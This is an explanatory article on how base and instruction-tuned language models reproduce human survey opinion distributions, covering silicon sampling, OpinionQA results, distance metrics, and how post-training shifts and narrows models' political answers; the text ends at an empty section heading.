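# Base and Instruction-Tuned Language Models as Simulators of Human Opinion

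## What does it mean for a language model to simulate a population's opinions?

A language model is a program that computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. A researcher can therefore give it a survey question, record how its answers are distributed across the options, and compare that distribution with real people's answers. Political scientists began doing this systematically around 2022. Market researchers now use simulated respondents too, mostly for early work such as pretesting a questionnaire.

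An opinion distribution gives the share of a population that chooses each answer to a question, or the probability a model assigns to each answer. A language model simulates a population's opinions by reproducing the population's distribution, both overall and for the groups within it. Predicting what a particular person will say is a different and harder task.

Researchers still disagree about how well the method works. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) cites a review of 25 studies that found good matches on some outcomes but distorted portrayals of groups and cross-cultural errors on others. In *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026), samples from GPT 5.4, a newer OpenAI model, still diverged meaningfully from human ones.

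Part of the disagreement may come from the kind of model each study tested. A base model has learned only to predict the next piece of text in a large corpus. Post-training is everything a developer then does to turn the base model into an assistant. The result is a tuned model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. *Emulate or Estimate?* (Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues, 2026) observes that the studies with negative results mostly tested tuned models.

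### How a base model is trained

Developers first split text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model receives the beginning of a document and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. Training then adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. This repeats over trillions of tokens.

The training objective rewards a model for getting proportions right, not for truth, tact or consistency. Suppose 60% of the documents that open with a particular question about gun laws go on to favour stricter laws, and 40% oppose them. The training penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual continuation, so it grows without limit as that probability nears zero. A model that always puts all its probability on the majority view therefore receives a very large penalty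 in the other 40% of cases. The average penalty is lowest for a model that splits its probability 60 to 40.

What a base model can learn about opinion therefore depends on its training corpus. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes the corpus for a family of open models in unusual detail. The main training mix held 5.93 trillion tokens from 3.87 billion documents. Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, supplied 76.1% of the tokens, academic PDFs 13.6% and program code 6.9%. Wikipedia and Wikibooks together made up 0.04%.

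The corpus has a great many authors, but they aren't a representative sample of the public. The Olmo team kept only English web pages, removed spam and duplicates, gave extra weight to science and software, and repeated the pages that a quality classifier scored highest. (The classifier's examples of good text included chatbot conversations.) A base model that learned the proportions in this corpus perfectly would still not match an electorate. After the main run, the team also trained the model on a further 100 billion tokens of "midtraining" data, deliberately including instruction data and worked-out reasoning to prepare it for post-training. Recent base models have thus already seen some assistant-style text, and the tuned models they are compared with have seen much more.

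*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) uses a toy experiment to show that one model can keep different authors apart instead of blending them into an average. Andreas generated 10,000 short documents from three types of imaginary author: A-types, who accept one set of propositions; B-types, who accept another; and O-types, who accept both sets, even where they contradict each other. No document named its author's type. A small neural network trained on these documents generated new ones in roughly the original proportions, with 31% consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type, and 36% consistent only with an O-type. A simple classifier could identify the author's type from the network's internal state with 98% accuracy. When Andreas set the starting state to the average for A-type documents, 89% of the propositions the network then generated were A-type.

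The encyclopedia's documents contradict one another, but each has a single author, so predicting the text well requires inferring what sort of author is writing. On this account, there is no reason to expect the model as a whole to hold one belief about a disputed proposition. Real models infer authors far less cleanly, as Andreas says, but the demonstration explains the logic of a persona prompt, a text that tells a model which person or group to answer as. The researcher supplies an opening that the right kind of author might have written, and the model should continue in that author's voice.

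### What post-training adds

A base model continues documents, which makes it awkward to talk to. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues asked GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 base model, why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It continued with a mock-mystical dialogue about socks and enlightenment. They addressed the problem by training GPT-3 with human feedback, which produced the InstructGPT models, and later assistants followed the same approach.

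The process starts with instruction tuning, which is supervised training on examples of instructions followed by good responses. A team of about 40 contractors wrote demonstrations, and the training set had about 13,000 prompts. The model still learns by predicting the next token, but the text now consists of good replies instead of the web at large.

Preference tuning comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), raters compare several responses to the same prompt; Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked between four and nine at a time. A second model, the reward model, learns to assign each response a score r that accounts for those choices. The usual assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, under which

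P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

If the two responses have equal scores, the rater is equally likely to pick either one, and if A's score is 2 higher, the rater picks A about 88% of the time. The language model then generates responses, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring ones more likely. The model is also penalized for moving far from the instruction-tuned model it started as, and a number β sets the strength of this penalty.

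Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, worked from a compact formula for the ideal end point of this process:

new probability of a response = old probability × e^(reward / β) / Z,

where Z is whatever makes the probabilities sum to 1. Take two responses that begin equally likely. If one has a reward higher by β, it ends with 73% of the probability; if the lead is 3β, it ends with 95%. Their own method, direct preference optimization (DPO), aims at the same end point without a separate reward model or any reinforcement learning. It trains directly on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the preferred one relative to the rejected one, with both measured against the starting model.

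Neither method contains a term for how many people hold a view. Rafailov and colleagues say this is intentional. A developer may want a model to recognize a misconception that half the public believes, but not to assert it in half of its answers. So a tuned model that fails to reproduce the public's opinions is behaving as it was trained to.

The preferences also come from a particular group, the InstructGPT contractors, who were mostly English speakers in the United States and Southeast Asia. They agreed with one another about 73% of the time, but most comparisons were judged by only one of them, so the data left out much of their disagreement. Ouyang and colleagues state that they aligned the model to this group's preferences and to the instructions they gave the group, not to human values in general.

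Tuning procedures also vary between models. Among the open models in *Represented but misread* (2026), OLMo 2 went through instruction tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. Apertus 1.5 went through reinforcement learning before DPO, and one version of Olmo 3 skipped instruction tuning. Because "tuned" covers all of these procedures, a finding about models tuned one way may not hold for models tuned another way.

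### Silicon samples

The use of language models as survey respondents goes back to *Out of One, Many* (Argyle, Busby and colleagues, 2022; published in *Political Analysis* in 2023). They used Davinci, the largest GPT-3 model, which had 175 billion parameters and no post-training. Earlier discussion had mostly treated bias as a single property of the whole model. Argyle and colleagues proposed that GPT-3 had many biases, each tied to a kind of speaker, and that the right prompt could select among them.

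They gave the name algorithmic fidelity to the degree to which a model's links between ideas, attitudes and social background mirror those found in human subgroups. A model with high fidelity should meet four criteria:

- readers cannot tell its responses from human ones;
- readers can infer the speaker's background from the response;
- the response follows naturally from the prompt;
- the relationships among attitudes, demographics and behaviour match those in human data.

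They set no numerical threshold for any of these.

The prompts were first-person backstories, one for each participant in a real survey. A typical one had the speaker say in turn that he was conservative, a strong Republican, white, male, upper-class and young, and broke off where he was about to list four words that describe Democrats. GPT-3 supplied the words. Drawing the backstories from a representative survey also corrects for who writes on the internet. If V is a vote and B a backstory, then

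P(V) = Σ P(V | B) × P(B),

where the sum runs over backstories. The survey supplies P(B), and only P(V | B) comes from the model. Argyle and colleagues called this silicon sampling.

Judges attributed 61.2% of GPT-3's word lists to a person, nearly the same as the 61.7% for lists written by people. They correctly guessed the writer's party somewhat less often from GPT-3's lists (52.8%) than from the human lists (60.1%), but both rates were above the 33% expected by chance.

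For voting, the team measured the probability that a sentence such as "In 2016, I voted for" would continue with one candidate's name or the other's. They used backstories from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The predicted Republican share was 0.391 for 2012, compared with 0.404 among the human respondents. For 2016 it was 0.432 compared with 0.477, and for 2020, after GPT-3's training data ended, 0.472 compared with 0.412. The predicted vote matched the respondent's own reported vote in 85% to 89% of cases.

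Much of that agreement came from party loyalty. Agreement reached 97% for strong partisans in all three years, but ranged from 53% to 62% for pure independents, little better than chance. To compute agreement, the team converted each probability into a vote using a cutoff of 0.5, so a model that gave every strong Republican a 51% chance of voting Republican would score the same as one that gave them 99%. The agreement figures are therefore good evidence that GPT-3 had the differences between groups roughly right, but much weaker evidence about the spread of opinion within a group.

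In a last experiment, which went beyond voting, each prompt was a mock interview containing a respondent's real answers to eleven questions, and GPT-3 answered a twelfth. The strength of association between pairs of answers, measured from 0 to 1, differed from the human figure by 0.026 on average. Argyle and colleagues claimed that GPT-3 could match the distribution of answers across many people, not the answers of each individual.

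### Three ways to read a distribution from a model

Argyle and colleagues read the model's probabilities in the voting study and sampled text in the other two. Later work has standardised both approaches and added a third.

The way to measure a model's opinions that takes the least computation is to look at the probabilities of the answer letters. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) did this in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* for OpinionQA, their collection of American polling questions. The prompt shows a question with options labelled A, B, C and so on, and the researcher takes the probability of each letter as the next token. The researcher then sets refusals aside and rescales the rest to sum to 1. If A to D receive 0.30, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, the opinion distribution is 0.50, 0.25, 0.17 and 0.08. The model never has to write an answer, but this is also the method's weakness,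 because a letter's position in the list can affect its probability.

In emulation, the model answers as one respondent at a time, and researchers pool the answers. Grief-Albert and colleagues generated 100 free-text replies per question. Their base models continued an interview transcript in which the participant had just said, for example, that they were a Democrat. They instructed their tuned models to answer as a person with that attribute. Another language model then sorted each reply into one of the survey's options, and it agreed with a human annotator on 74% of a checked sample. This method is closest to how a survey works, but the sorting step adds its own errors, and roughly a fifth of the base models' replies were too messy to sort.

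In estimation, the researcher doesn't simulate individual respondents but asks the model what percentage of a population gives each answer. A tuned model can follow that instruction directly. For a base model, Grief-Albert and colleagues wrote the beginning of a sentence that introduces an estimated distribution and let the model fill in the numbers.

These readings can give different results for the same model. In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) told a model the bias of a coin and asked it to simulate a flip. The probabilities it assigned to "H" and "T" were far from the stated bias. The result was much closer when the model stated the chance of heads or wrote out 30 flips in a row. The row of flips is a hybrid, because all the draws sit in one response and later ones can make up for earlier ones. A claim about a model's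 opinion distribution is therefore incomplete without the method used to obtain that distribution. The choice of model, the sampling settings and the amount of demographic detail in the prompt may matter too, and *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) treats them as decisions that need their own testing.

### Scoring the match

Write H(i) for the share of people who choose option i, and M(i) for the model's share. Total variation distance (TVD) is half the sum of the absolute differences:

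TVD = ½ Σ |H(i) − M(i)|.

Total variation distance (TVD) runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap, and equals the share of answers that would have to change for the two to match. It ignores the order of the options, which is a drawback when the options form a scale. Santurkar and colleagues give the example of a public that unanimously answers "a great deal". A model that always answers "a fair amount", the next step down, and a model that always answers "not at all" would each have a TVD of 1 from that public.

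Wasserstein distance accounts for both how much probability must move to turn one distribution into the other and how far it must move. It is the smallest possible total of probability moved times distance moved. If adjacent options are one step apart, it equals the sum, over the options, of the absolute difference between the two cumulative probabilities. On a four-option scale, the two models in that example score 1 and 3. The equal spacing is an assumption, since nobody knows whether "a great deal" is as far from "a fair amount" as "not much" is from "not at all".

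Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread over the options:

entropy = −Σ p(i) log₂ p(i).

The entropy of a model's answers is 0 when every answer is the same and, with four options, at most 2 bits. To compare the model with people, the researcher must also compute the entropy of people's answers.

Suppose a question has four ordered options, scored 1 to 4, and people choose them in the proportions 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for an average answer of 2.0. Here is how four hypothetical models compare.

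| Model's answers | Average | TVD | Wasserstein | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always the first option | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Always the second option | 2.0 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Uniform guess (0.25 each) | 2.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 2 |
| Reversed (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) | 3.0 | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.85 |
| *People* | *2.0* | *0* | *0* | *1.85* |

The model that always gives the most popular answer does worse than the uniform guesser on both distances, even though it has correctly identified the most common opinion and the guesser has no information. It does worse because it never gives the answers chosen by the other 60% of people.

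The same pattern appears in real survey data. Across the questions in Meister and colleagues' benchmark, a uniform guess had an average TVD of 0.363, while putting all the probability on the true majority answer gave 0.712. A simulator that correctly identifies the majority answer can therefore score worse than a uniform guess if it puts too much probability on that answer, so any such comparison should include a uniform baseline. A perfect score is out of reach because of sampling noise. Thirty draws from the true human distribution still had an average TVD of 0.115.

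### Three kinds of failure

A single distance can hide quite different faults, and the table already contains two of them.

The reversed model's answers have exactly the right amount of variety but the wrong average view. Meister and colleagues found this kind of error when they asked models to answer as Democrats about their interest in books. The simulated Democrats said they were "very likely" to read a given book 25% of the time, compared with 12% for real Democrats.

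The model that always picks the second option gets the average exactly right but produces no variation within the group, which a check of the mean alone would miss. Researchers often call this lack of variation mode collapse, meaning that a model's outputs concentrate on one or a few answers where many would be appropriate.

The remaining fault, wrong differences between groups, can appear only when there are at least two groups. If we add a second group of equal size whose answers run the other way (0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4), the combined population splits evenly, with 0.25 on each option. A model that guesses uniformly matches that total exactly but erases every difference between the groups. A model that exaggerates them, with everyone in one group picking the first option and everyone in the other picking the last, also gets the combined average right, at 2.5. Its pooled answers vary even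 more than the human ones although everyone within each group agrees, so variation in a pooled sample doesn't prove that there is variation within groups.

In practice, models can either understate or overstate the differences between groups. Grief-Albert and colleagues measured the total variation distance between pairs of groups. The distances were about 70% of the human size in the base models they tested and roughly double the human size in the tuned models.

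## Whose opinions does a model give when no persona is requested?

A model produces an opinion distribution even when the prompt contains nothing about who is answering. Any persona prompt has to move the model away from this default, so it helps to know what that default is and how post-training changes it.

### OpinionQA

Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA from 15 polls that the Pew Research Center ran between 2017 and 2021. Its 1,498 multiple-choice questions cover subjects such as guns, abortion, privacy and family life. Pew records its respondents' backgrounds, which let the team compute the distribution of human answers for the American public as a whole and for each of 60 demographic groups.

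They put the questions to nine models from two developers, OpenAI and AI21 Labs. Four were base models: OpenAI's ada (350 million parameters) and davinci (the GPT-3 model that Argyle and colleagues used), and AI21's j1-grande and j1-jumbo. The other five had some post-training. The newest of OpenAI's tuned models, text-davinci-003, had gone through RLHF.

For each question, the team compared the probabilities of the answer letters with the human distribution:

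score = 1 − W / (N − 1),

where W is the Wasserstein distance and N is the number of options, leaving out refusals. The largest possible distance is N − 1, so the score runs from 0 to 1. The team averaged it over all the questions.

An uninformed model can score quite well on this scale. In the earlier four-option example, a uniform guess scores 0.83 and a model that always picks the second option scores 0.73. Comparisons between people make the scores easier to interpret. Each of the 60 groups was closer to the public as a whole than any model was. Most models were about as far from the public as Democrats and Republicans are from each other on climate change.

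The base models matched public opinion more closely than OpenAI's tuned models did. When the team shuffled the answer options to check for order effects, the four base models scored between 0.804 and 0.814, and OpenAI's four tuned models scored between 0.656 and 0.710. AI21's tuned model, j1-grande-v2-beta, scored 0.801, just below the base models. On a subset of 500 contentious questions with the options in their usual order, davinci scored 0.793 and text-davinci-003 scored 0.699. Adding an example of the answer format to the prompt raised davinci's score to 0.852 and lowered text-davinci-003's to 0.684.

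A weak model can score well on this measure by spreading its probability fairly evenly, as the uniform guesser does, so these scores don't show that the base models had learned much about American opinion. Ada scored higher than davinci with every ideological group, although davinci has 500 times as many parameters.

### A shift toward liberals that is only relative

The study's scores by political ideology show something more specific than its often-cited finding that human feedback moved models toward liberal opinions.

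| Respondents | davinci (base) | text-davinci-003 (tuned) | Change | j1-grande (base) | j1-grande-v2-beta (tuned) | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | −0.111 | 0.805 | 0.778 | −0.027 |
| Conservative | 0.773 | 0.683 | −0.090 | 0.800 | 0.780 | −0.020 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | −0.087 | 0.810 | 0.804 | −0.006 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | −0.053 | 0.786 | 0.788 | +0.002 |
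| Very liberal | 0.768 | 0.711 | −0.057 | 0.780 | 0.782 | +0.002 |

The base model davinci fit very conservative and liberal respondents almost equally well. Compared with davinci, text-davinci-003 fit every group worse, even liberals, who became its best-matched group only because its fit with everyone else fell further.

The comparison between those two models is imperfect, because OpenAI developed text-davinci-003 from a different base model, code-davinci-002. The AI21 models are a closer pair, though Santurkar and colleagues warn that j1-grande may have had some instruction tuning. In that pair, the fit with conservatives fell slightly and the fit with liberals barely changed. The small tuned model text-ada-001 showed no leftward tilt. It fit conservatives (0.707) slightly better than liberals (0.696), and ada had favoured conservatives by a similar margin of about 0.01. The leftward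 shift therefore varied a good deal even among the original nine models.

In the OpinionQA results by party, the base model davinci fit Democrats (0.781) a little better than Republicans (0.769), and the base model ada fit the two about equally (0.804 and 0.805). These figures don't show a clear lean to the right, although *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (Fulay, Brannon and colleagues, 2024) summarises the OpinionQA result as a move from right-leaning base models to left-leaning tuned ones.

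Education and income followed the same pattern as ideology. The score for davinci was 0.801 among people who had not finished high school and 0.775 among those with postgraduate degrees. The order reversed for text-davinci-003, which scored 0.684 and 0.716. The base model also fit people with family incomes under $30,000 better than those with $100,000 or more, and text-davinci-003 did the opposite. The tuned model again fit all of these groups worse than davinci did.

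The fit is worse mainly because text-davinci-003 typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single option. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating of over 99%. To see whose views these answers matched, Santurkar and colleagues sharpened each group's human distribution until nearly all of it sat on the group's most popular answer. text-davinci-003 matched the sharpened distributions of liberals and moderates well. Comparing only the most popular answers would therefore suggest that the model represented Democrats, even though it had dropped the disagreements among them. Why post-training narrows the spread is a separate question from why the answers lean in a particular direction.

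The direction may come from the people who supplied the feedback. OpenAI's tuned models best fit groups that resemble the contractors in the InstructGPT paper, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65. But OpenAI hasn't disclosed who rated responses for its production models, so the resemblance is only suggestive. The feedback also can't explain the whole pattern, because davinci, which was trained without contractors' feedback, already fit people over 65 worse (0.770) than people under 30 (0.795).

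The "liberal" label also describes an average over topics. On religion, the answers of both text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were closer to those of conservatives. The group that best matched a model on a single topic was also its best match overall only 56% of the time for davinci and 58% for text-davinci-003.

### What steering repaired

Santurkar and colleagues then tried to correct the defaults by naming a group in the prompt. They tested this for 22 groups on the 500 contentious questions, using three kinds of persona prompt: a previous survey answer, a short self-description, and an instruction to answer as a member of the group. For each question they kept whichever prompt worked best, so the results are an optimistic estimate.

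Most models moved only modestly closer to the group named in the prompt. Steering didn't remove the differences between groups, because the fit improved by roughly the same amount for all of them. With the best prompts, the base model davinci scored 0.845 for conservatives and 0.828 for liberals, while the tuned model text-davinci-003 scored 0.748 and 0.773. The tuned model still fit liberals better than conservatives, and fit both worse than the base model did.

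This kind of prompt is still unreliable with newer tuned models. In *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision*, Kambhatla, Gautam and colleagues (2025) used the same score on 38 OpinionQA questions, sampling five answers per question from each of five tuned models, including Claude 3.5 and Llama 3.2. The average score was 0.725 without demographic information and 0.727 with it. Five samples give a very rough distribution, but a large benefit from the demographic information should still have been visible.

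### Opinions across countries

OpinionQA covers only the United States. *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models* (Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to other countries with GlobalOpinionQA, a set of 2,556 questions. Most come from Pew's Global Attitudes surveys and the rest from the World Values Survey. Similarity was 1 minus the Jensen-Shannon distance, which, like total variation distance, ignores the order of the answer options.

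The study tested one Anthropic model, trained with RLHF and Constitutional AI, which uses a written list of principles. By default, the model's answers were closest to those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia, and some European and South American countries. Like text-davinci-003, it was often far too confident. Asked to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy, it gave the economy a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of people in the United States, 49% in Turkey and 83% in Russia chose the economy.

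Asking how someone from a particular country would respond moved the answers toward that country's opinions, sometimes much too far. About 31% of Russians call sex between unmarried adults morally unacceptable. The model's figure was 0.8% by default and 73.9% when the prompt asked for a Russian's answer. Translating the questions into Russian, Chinese or Turkish did not have the same effect. Even in Russian, the answers stayed closer to American, Canadian and European opinion than to Russian opinion.

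The study had no base model for comparison, so it can't show whether post-training produced the Western default. Most of the model's pretraining text was in English and most of its human feedback came from North Americans, so either could explain it. Durmus and colleagues mention in a footnote that they varied the amount of RLHF and, to their surprise, found no strong effect on whose opinions the model resembled. This is somewhat at odds with RLHF being the main cause.

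### Does the reward signal favour some groups?

If preference tuning moves a model's opinions, the reward model is an obvious place to look for the cause. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, tested seven open reward models on 493 OpinionQA questions. Elle had them score each possible answer and converted the scores r into an opinion distribution with the formula

P(option) = e^r(option) / Σ e^r,

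where the sum runs over all the options, and then applied the OpinionQA score.

The reward models best matched people from the American South with less formal education, and people with incomes under $30,000 also ranked high. This profile looks much more like davinci's than text-davinci-003's, and on this evidence reward models don't favour the opinions of educated liberals. The ranking of groups was fairly consistent across the seven models, with an average rank correlation of 0.67 (1 would mean identical rankings). Naming a group in the prompt barely helped, and most reward models matched the groups better without it.

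A different test gave the opposite result. Fulay and colleagues had GPT-3.5 write 13,855 pairs of political statements, one left-leaning and one right-leaning on the same topic, and compared the scores that three open reward models gave to each side. All three scored the left-leaning statements higher on average, and the gap was larger in the larger models. The lean was strong on climate but reversed on taxation. Two of the three, UltraRM and a model from the OpenAssistant project, are also among Elle's seven reward models, so the choice of models can't fully explain the difference in results.

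Both results can be true because they measure different things. Suppose a reward model gives a liberal answer a score of 1.0 and a conservative answer 0.8. Elle's formula turns these scores into 55% and 45%, which resembles an evenly divided group. But preference tuning magnifies reward differences when β is small. If the two answers start out equally likely and β is 0.1, the liberal answer's probability rises to 88%. Small, consistent differences of the kind Fulay and colleagues measured could therefore shift a model's opinions substantially, even if the reward model's own distribution resembles a group with mixed views. Neither study tested this by training a language model with these reward models.

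To find the source of the lean, Fulay and colleagues also trained new reward models only to prefer true statements to false ones, using data from which they had removed explicitly political content. In 11 of 12 cases, these models also scored left-leaning statements higher. The team ruled out some simple explanations, such as differences in wording, for most of the datasets, but did not find the cause. Part of the lean may come from the base model. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports that reward models built on Llama and on Gemma, base models from Meta and Google, differ systematically in the values they reward. The differences remained when the researchers trained their own reward models and controlled for the data. A reward model's scores can therefore reflect its base model as well as what raters preferred.

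### Does the shift still hold?

On American political surveys, models mostly give answers closer to those of Democrats than Republicans. The most direct evidence comes from *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025), which compared 43 models with 60,000 respondents to the Cooperative Election Study, an academic survey. The researchers reduced answers to 46 policy questions to a single left-right score, on which strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model they placed on this scale fell on the Democratic side. The prompt asked the model to pretend to be an American voter, without specifying which kind, but most models gave broadly similar answers when the researchers dropped that instruction.

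The same study compared base and tuned versions of three models: Falcon 3, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen 2.5 7B. On the 2022 questions, the base versions of Falcon and Qwen were near the political centre, while base Llama was already between weak and strong Democrats at −1.73. The tuned versions were all around −2.75, close to strong Democrats. The shift was 3.4 points for Qwen, 2.9 for Falcon and 1.0 for Llama. The models shifted in the same direction on the 2024 questions.

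A base model in the "centre" may not hold moderate opinions, because a model with no political pattern would also land there. Aldahoul and colleagues used each model's most common answer to each question, and the base models gave a nearly even mix of liberal and conservative answers. In *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025), where models gave yes-or-no answers for political candidates, base Llama 70B's probability of "yes" averaged 55%, with a standard deviation of only 9 points. The tuned version averaged 50%, with a standard deviation of 41 points. *Large Language Models are Perplexed by some Political Parties* (2026) cites work by Labat and colleagues in which base models' answers varied so much with the wording that a survey couldn't measure their bias. The three base models in Aldahoul and colleagues' comparison were fairly stable when the answer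 order changed, but the team excluded a fourth, Mistral Nemo, because it always chose the first option. The evidence that tuned models are left of centre is therefore stronger than the evidence about the political position of base models.

Scores on OpinionQA have changed little. *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) gives GPT-4.1, a tuned OpenAI model from 2025, a score of 0.709 with Democrats and 0.662 with Republicans, compared with 0.718 and 0.679 for text-davinci-003 in the earlier study. The two studies used slightly different question sets, but in both, the tuned model fit Democrats better than Republicans and fit neither party as well as the base model davinci did.

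Results look different when models can decline to take a side. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) tested matched base and tuned models on politicians' social media posts. Tuning raised the share of neutral responses from 3.1% to 22.1% for Gemma, from 0% to 11.4% for Llama and from 5.1% to 16.2% for Qwen. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) had six tuned models write about 107 issues in the 2026 Swedish election. OpenAI's GPT produced mostly neutral or ambivalent text on 77 issues, while xAI's Grok mostly supported the proposition on 50. The propositions pointed in various political directions, so this support doesn't place Grok on the left or right. A forced choice between "support" and "oppose" would hide such neutrality, so the leftward shift on surveys doesn't measure how often a tuned model takes a side in ordinary use.

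The direction also depends on the training data. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tracked the stances of four Llama 3 and Qwen 3 base models on 550 value-laden questions throughout post-training. Instruction tuning changed these stances the most, often very early. When they trained a small Llama model on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT, the probability of a neutral stance on immigration rose by 0.38. Training the same model on Alpaca, a synthetic set of instructions and responses, barely changed that probability and raised the probability of a supportive stance by 0.15.

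Preference tuning on a standard dataset changed stances less, which Bhatia and colleagues found was because the preferred and rejected responses usually expressed nearly the same values. Still, one common algorithm raised support on climate change by 0.20. When the team built preference pairs that differed in values, preference tuning could change a model's stances substantially.

Training can also shift a model's default answers in whichever direction the researcher chooses. In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) trained models toward one side or the other of six cultural disagreements, such as individualism versus collectivism. The default answers moved toward the trained side every time, even when the model had initially leaned the other way.

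A tuned model could acquire a clear political lean from a dataset that contains only somewhat more of one side's opinions, even if no developer intended it. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, trained three base models on OpinionQA questions for which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They varied the share of training examples that gave each group's answer. On the questions covered in training, all five training sequences they tried produced a model that leaned further toward the side with more examples than the data did. The models also leaned that way on questions outside the training set, but less strongly.

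## Which model is the better stand-in for members of a group?

The OpinionQA steering tests did not settle how base and tuned models compare, partly because davinci and text-davinci-003 did not share a base model. Grief-Albert and colleagues ran a better-controlled test, using three base models and the tuned version of each. They tested all six on emulation (answering as one member of a group at a time) and estimation (stating the group's percentages directly).

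The models were Alibaba's Qwen3-14B and the versions of Olmo 3 with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The larger tuned Olmo came from the 3.1 release. The 59 questions, each with four options, came from a September 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. The models answered under seven conditions: with no group specified, and as a Democrat, a Republican, a very liberal person, a very conservative person, a Protestant and an upper-income person.

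The setup made varied answers from the tuned models more likely. The team sampled from them at a temperature of 1.5, which flattens a model's probabilities so that unlikely words come up more often. When no group was specified, the prompt also asked for responses reflecting the full range of American opinion.

### Results for the three pairs

The table gives each model's average error across the seven conditions, so lower is better.

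| Model | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-14B, base | 0.263 | 0.457 | 0.236 | 0.492 |
| Qwen3-14B, tuned | 0.458 | 0.703 | 0.213 | 0.422 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.248 | 0.415 | 0.278 | 0.605 |
| Olmo 3 7B, tuned | 0.372 | 0.573 | 0.285 | 0.603 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.274 | 0.443 | 0.223 | 0.460 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B, tuned | 0.427 | 0.643 | 0.185 | 0.347 |
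| Claude Opus 4.6, tuned | – | – | 0.142 | 0.267 |

In emulation, the base model did better than its tuned counterpart in every condition on both measures, although on TVD it was often no better than a uniform guess. The smallest gap in TVD was for the 7B Olmo models with no group specified (0.236 for the base model and 0.290 for the tuned one). The largest was for Qwen answering as a very conservative person (0.284 and 0.597). The tuned model's Wasserstein distance there was 1.02, so correcting its answers would mean moving them by an average of about one option.

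The tuned models also repeated themselves across replies. The overlap between two replies, measured by the two-word sequences their first 25 words had in common, was 8 to 14 times as large in the tuned models as in the base models, despite the high temperature.

In estimation, by contrast, the tuned Qwen and the larger tuned Olmo did better than their base versions, while the two 7B models were about level. For very conservative people, however, all three base models made slightly or clearly better estimates than the tuned models, as measured by TVD.

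A researcher who needs only percentages should therefore ask a capable tuned model for them directly. The larger tuned Olmo's estimates had an average TVD of 0.185 and Claude's 0.142, compared with 0.248 for the best simulated sample from any base model. The comparison is slightly uneven because the models were shown the answer options when estimating percentages but not when simulating replies. A researcher who needs the individual replies, to read them or to let simulated people interact, has more reason to use a base model. Two earlier opinion simulators, SubPOP and Anthology, used base models because tuned ones skewed the opinions.

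This was a small test on one topic, using models far smaller than the leading commercial ones, whose base versions aren't public. In *Balancing Large Language Model Alignment and Algorithmic Fidelity in Social Science Research*, Lyman, Hepner and colleagues (2025) compared tuned and untuned versions of six open models and concluded that neither kind is better for every simulation. Base models may reflect a fuller range of views but be harder to steer into a role, while tuned models follow instructions better but sometimes refuse or moralise.

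### Distances between groups

Grief-Albert and colleagues also checked whether the models reproduced the distances between groups. For each of the 15 pairs among the six groups, they computed the TVD between the two groups' answers, first in the Pew data and then in each model's simulated answers. They asked whether the pairs that were far apart in the Pew data were also far apart in the model, and how large the model's distances were compared with the human ones.

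The base models ranked pairs of groups by disagreement fairly well, with rank correlations between 0.61 and 0.75, compared with 0.35 to 0.59 for the tuned models. The 32B base and tuned models were almost equal (0.61 and 0.59), so post-training made the ranking only slightly worse at that size.

The distances between groups averaged 66% to 70% of the human distances in the base models and 201% to 224% in the tuned models. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another favour a new tax, a distance of 0.20. A base model that shrinks the distance to 70% of its size might give 57% and 43%, while a tuned model that doubles it might give 70% and 30%. In the second case, the minority within each group has also fallen from 40% to 30%, so the same error makes the groups too different from each other and each group too uniform.

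The 70% figure is approximate. Each base model gave roughly 80 usable answers per question and group. Two samples of that size from one evenly divided population would differ by a TVD of about 0.11 by chance, so sampling noise makes groups look further apart than they are. Random errors in sorting the replies into answer options make groups look more alike, because they pull every group toward the same mixture. Sampling noise can't explain the doubling in tuned models, though, because the base models' more varied answers contain more of it and their distances were still too small.

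A more serious complication is that the prompts had the base models continue an interview transcript and the tuned models follow an instruction. An earlier study of ChatGPT gives reason to suspect that this difference caused some of the exaggeration.

### Missing variation within groups

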